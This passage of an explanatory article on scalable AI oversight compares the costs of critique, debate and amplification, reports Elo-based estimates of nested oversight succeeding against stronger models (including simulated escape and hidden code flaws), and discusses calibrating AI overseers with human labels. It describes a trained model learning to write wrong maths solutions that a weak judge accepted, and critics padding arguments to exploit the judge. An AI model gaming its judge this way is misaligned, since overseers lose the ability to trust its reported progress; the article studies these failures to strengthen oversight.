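The way the help worked may explain part of this. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. In amplification, the person does more, choosing the sub-questions and deciding how the answers fit together. The comparisons are also observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

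### Extra minutes and model calls

These methods take quite different amounts of human time. The table assumes a wage of $20 an hour and a reading speed of 240 words a minute. The debate and critique lengths follow limits used in experiments, and the other quantities are invented for illustration.

| Method | What the person does | Extra time | Wages | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Reads 150 words | 0.6 minutes | 21 cents | 1 |
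| Debate | Reads 600 words | 2.5 minutes | 83 cents | 6 |
| Amplification | Writes five questions in 3 minutes, reads 500 words of answers | 5 minutes | $1.70 | 5 |
| Tree of questions | Answers 20 questions in 20 seconds each | 7 minutes | $2.20 | At least 20, plus updates to the tree |

These times don't include checking the claims, but checking is what made critiques useful in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. If the person spends five minutes running the code a critic says is broken, the critique costs nearly $2. If each assistant in the amplification example also splits its question into five, the number of model calls rises from 5 to 30, but the person's work stays the same.

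Using a lot of computation to save a little human time can make sense. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a protocol that reduces the work a verifier does to check a long calculation, but takes about 60 times as much machine work as doing the calculation directly. If an answer costs 2 cents to generate, 60 times that is $1.20, which would pay for less than four minutes of a person's time at $20 an hour. The experiment used simple artificial calculations, though, so nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for realistic work.

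### When the model is far more capable

Help from AI systems may stop working as the gap between overseer and model grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{model}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

The two *E* terms are the ratings. A player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about 9% of the time. The team measured general ability from public votes on chatbots' answers, then had models of different ability play four games in which a guard tries to stop or catch an opponent. This gave each model a separate rating for each role.

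They used these ratings to estimate how often "nested" oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. All four estimates fall further against stronger systems. Even the debate figure is modest, because a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time.

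Every step in the chain has to succeed, so if three steps each work 80% of the time, the whole chain works only 51% of the time. All the players were language models, so the results don't show how well a person would do, and a simulated escape is different from a real one. But the results suggest choosing oversight tasks in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees. In the team's main debate experiment, greater ability helped judges but not debaters. In the experiment with flaws hidden in code, it helped the attacker more than the overseer.

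### Combining live feedback with assisted judgment

People will never review most queries, however good the assistance they get. A company can use the judgments they do make to train or adjust an AI overseer, which then covers the rest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests training models to copy the most successful human judges rather than the average one, since many people struggle to find a system's errors when they know it is mostly right.

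The company also needs fresh human judgments to check the AI overseer. Suppose the overseer approves 950,000 of a million answers. People examine a random 1,000 of the approved answers and find that 20 are bad, so an estimated 2% of all approved answers, or about 19,000, are bad. At a minute per answer, the check costs $333, or 0.03 cents per answer across the million. Repeating it every week would show whether the overseer is getting worse as the model or its users change.

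This estimate depends on how well the reviewers recognise bad answers. If they catch only half and find 20 among the 1,000, about 40 are actually bad, and the company will believe its overseer is twice as good as it is. Assisted judgment is most valuable here. If a specialist paid $111 an hour, the average rate Mercor reported, spends ten minutes on each answer with the help of a critique, checking all 1,000 costs $18,500. Spread over all the answers the overseer handles, that is still less than 2 cents each, because so few need this check.

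Live labels can also control how strict an overseer is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses them to adjust a group of AI overseers so that an agent's long-run rate of violations stays near a chosen target. The overseers become stricter after a violation and more lenient after a harmless action. With a target of 10%, for example, each violation could tighten the limit by 0.9 units and each harmless action loosen it by 0.1, so the changes balance when one action in ten is a violation. In tests with that target, the violation rates were 9.7% for a coding agent and 10.9% in text-based games.

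The guarantee assumes that the system learns after every step whether the action was harmful. In a live service, people could label only a sample of actions, often after a delay. According to the paper, controlling a long-run average also doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes, a limitation shared with Christiano's low-stakes setting.

### Could AI overseers make human input on each query unnecessary?

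Several results suggest that AI judges could replace most people. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and Jain and colleagues' fact-checker beat the average rater by more than 12 points. Adding people to a good AI judge may also improve accuracy very little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), choosing between human and AI answers by their confidence was only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and models, and even with the best selection rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

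The opposing view is that AI judges fail in ways that other AI systems share or can exploit. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for people and models. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would therefore have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, but it is hard to know when to believe the person. Adding more AI judges doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that agreement among such judges isn't evidence that they are correct, and suggests combining AI labels with a subset labelled by people.

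An experiment at Google DeepMind supports both sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

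The team then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it more when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. No human judged any solution during this training, so the result supports the hope that AI overseers can keep one another honest.

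But in early runs, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team stopped this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, but this also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably learn to exploit the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them.

The researchers could see the judge failing only because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training. Without one, a developer would have seen the reward rise and might have concluded that the model was improving. Human judgments on a random sample can replace the answer key if the people can recognise the errors.

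The evidence therefore favours using AI judges for routine queries and having people check those judges, but it is much weaker for removing people altogether. These people should judge some cases before they see any AI verdict, because in Shi and colleagues' experiment the assisted reviewers missed more of the mistakes that an AI judge would also miss.
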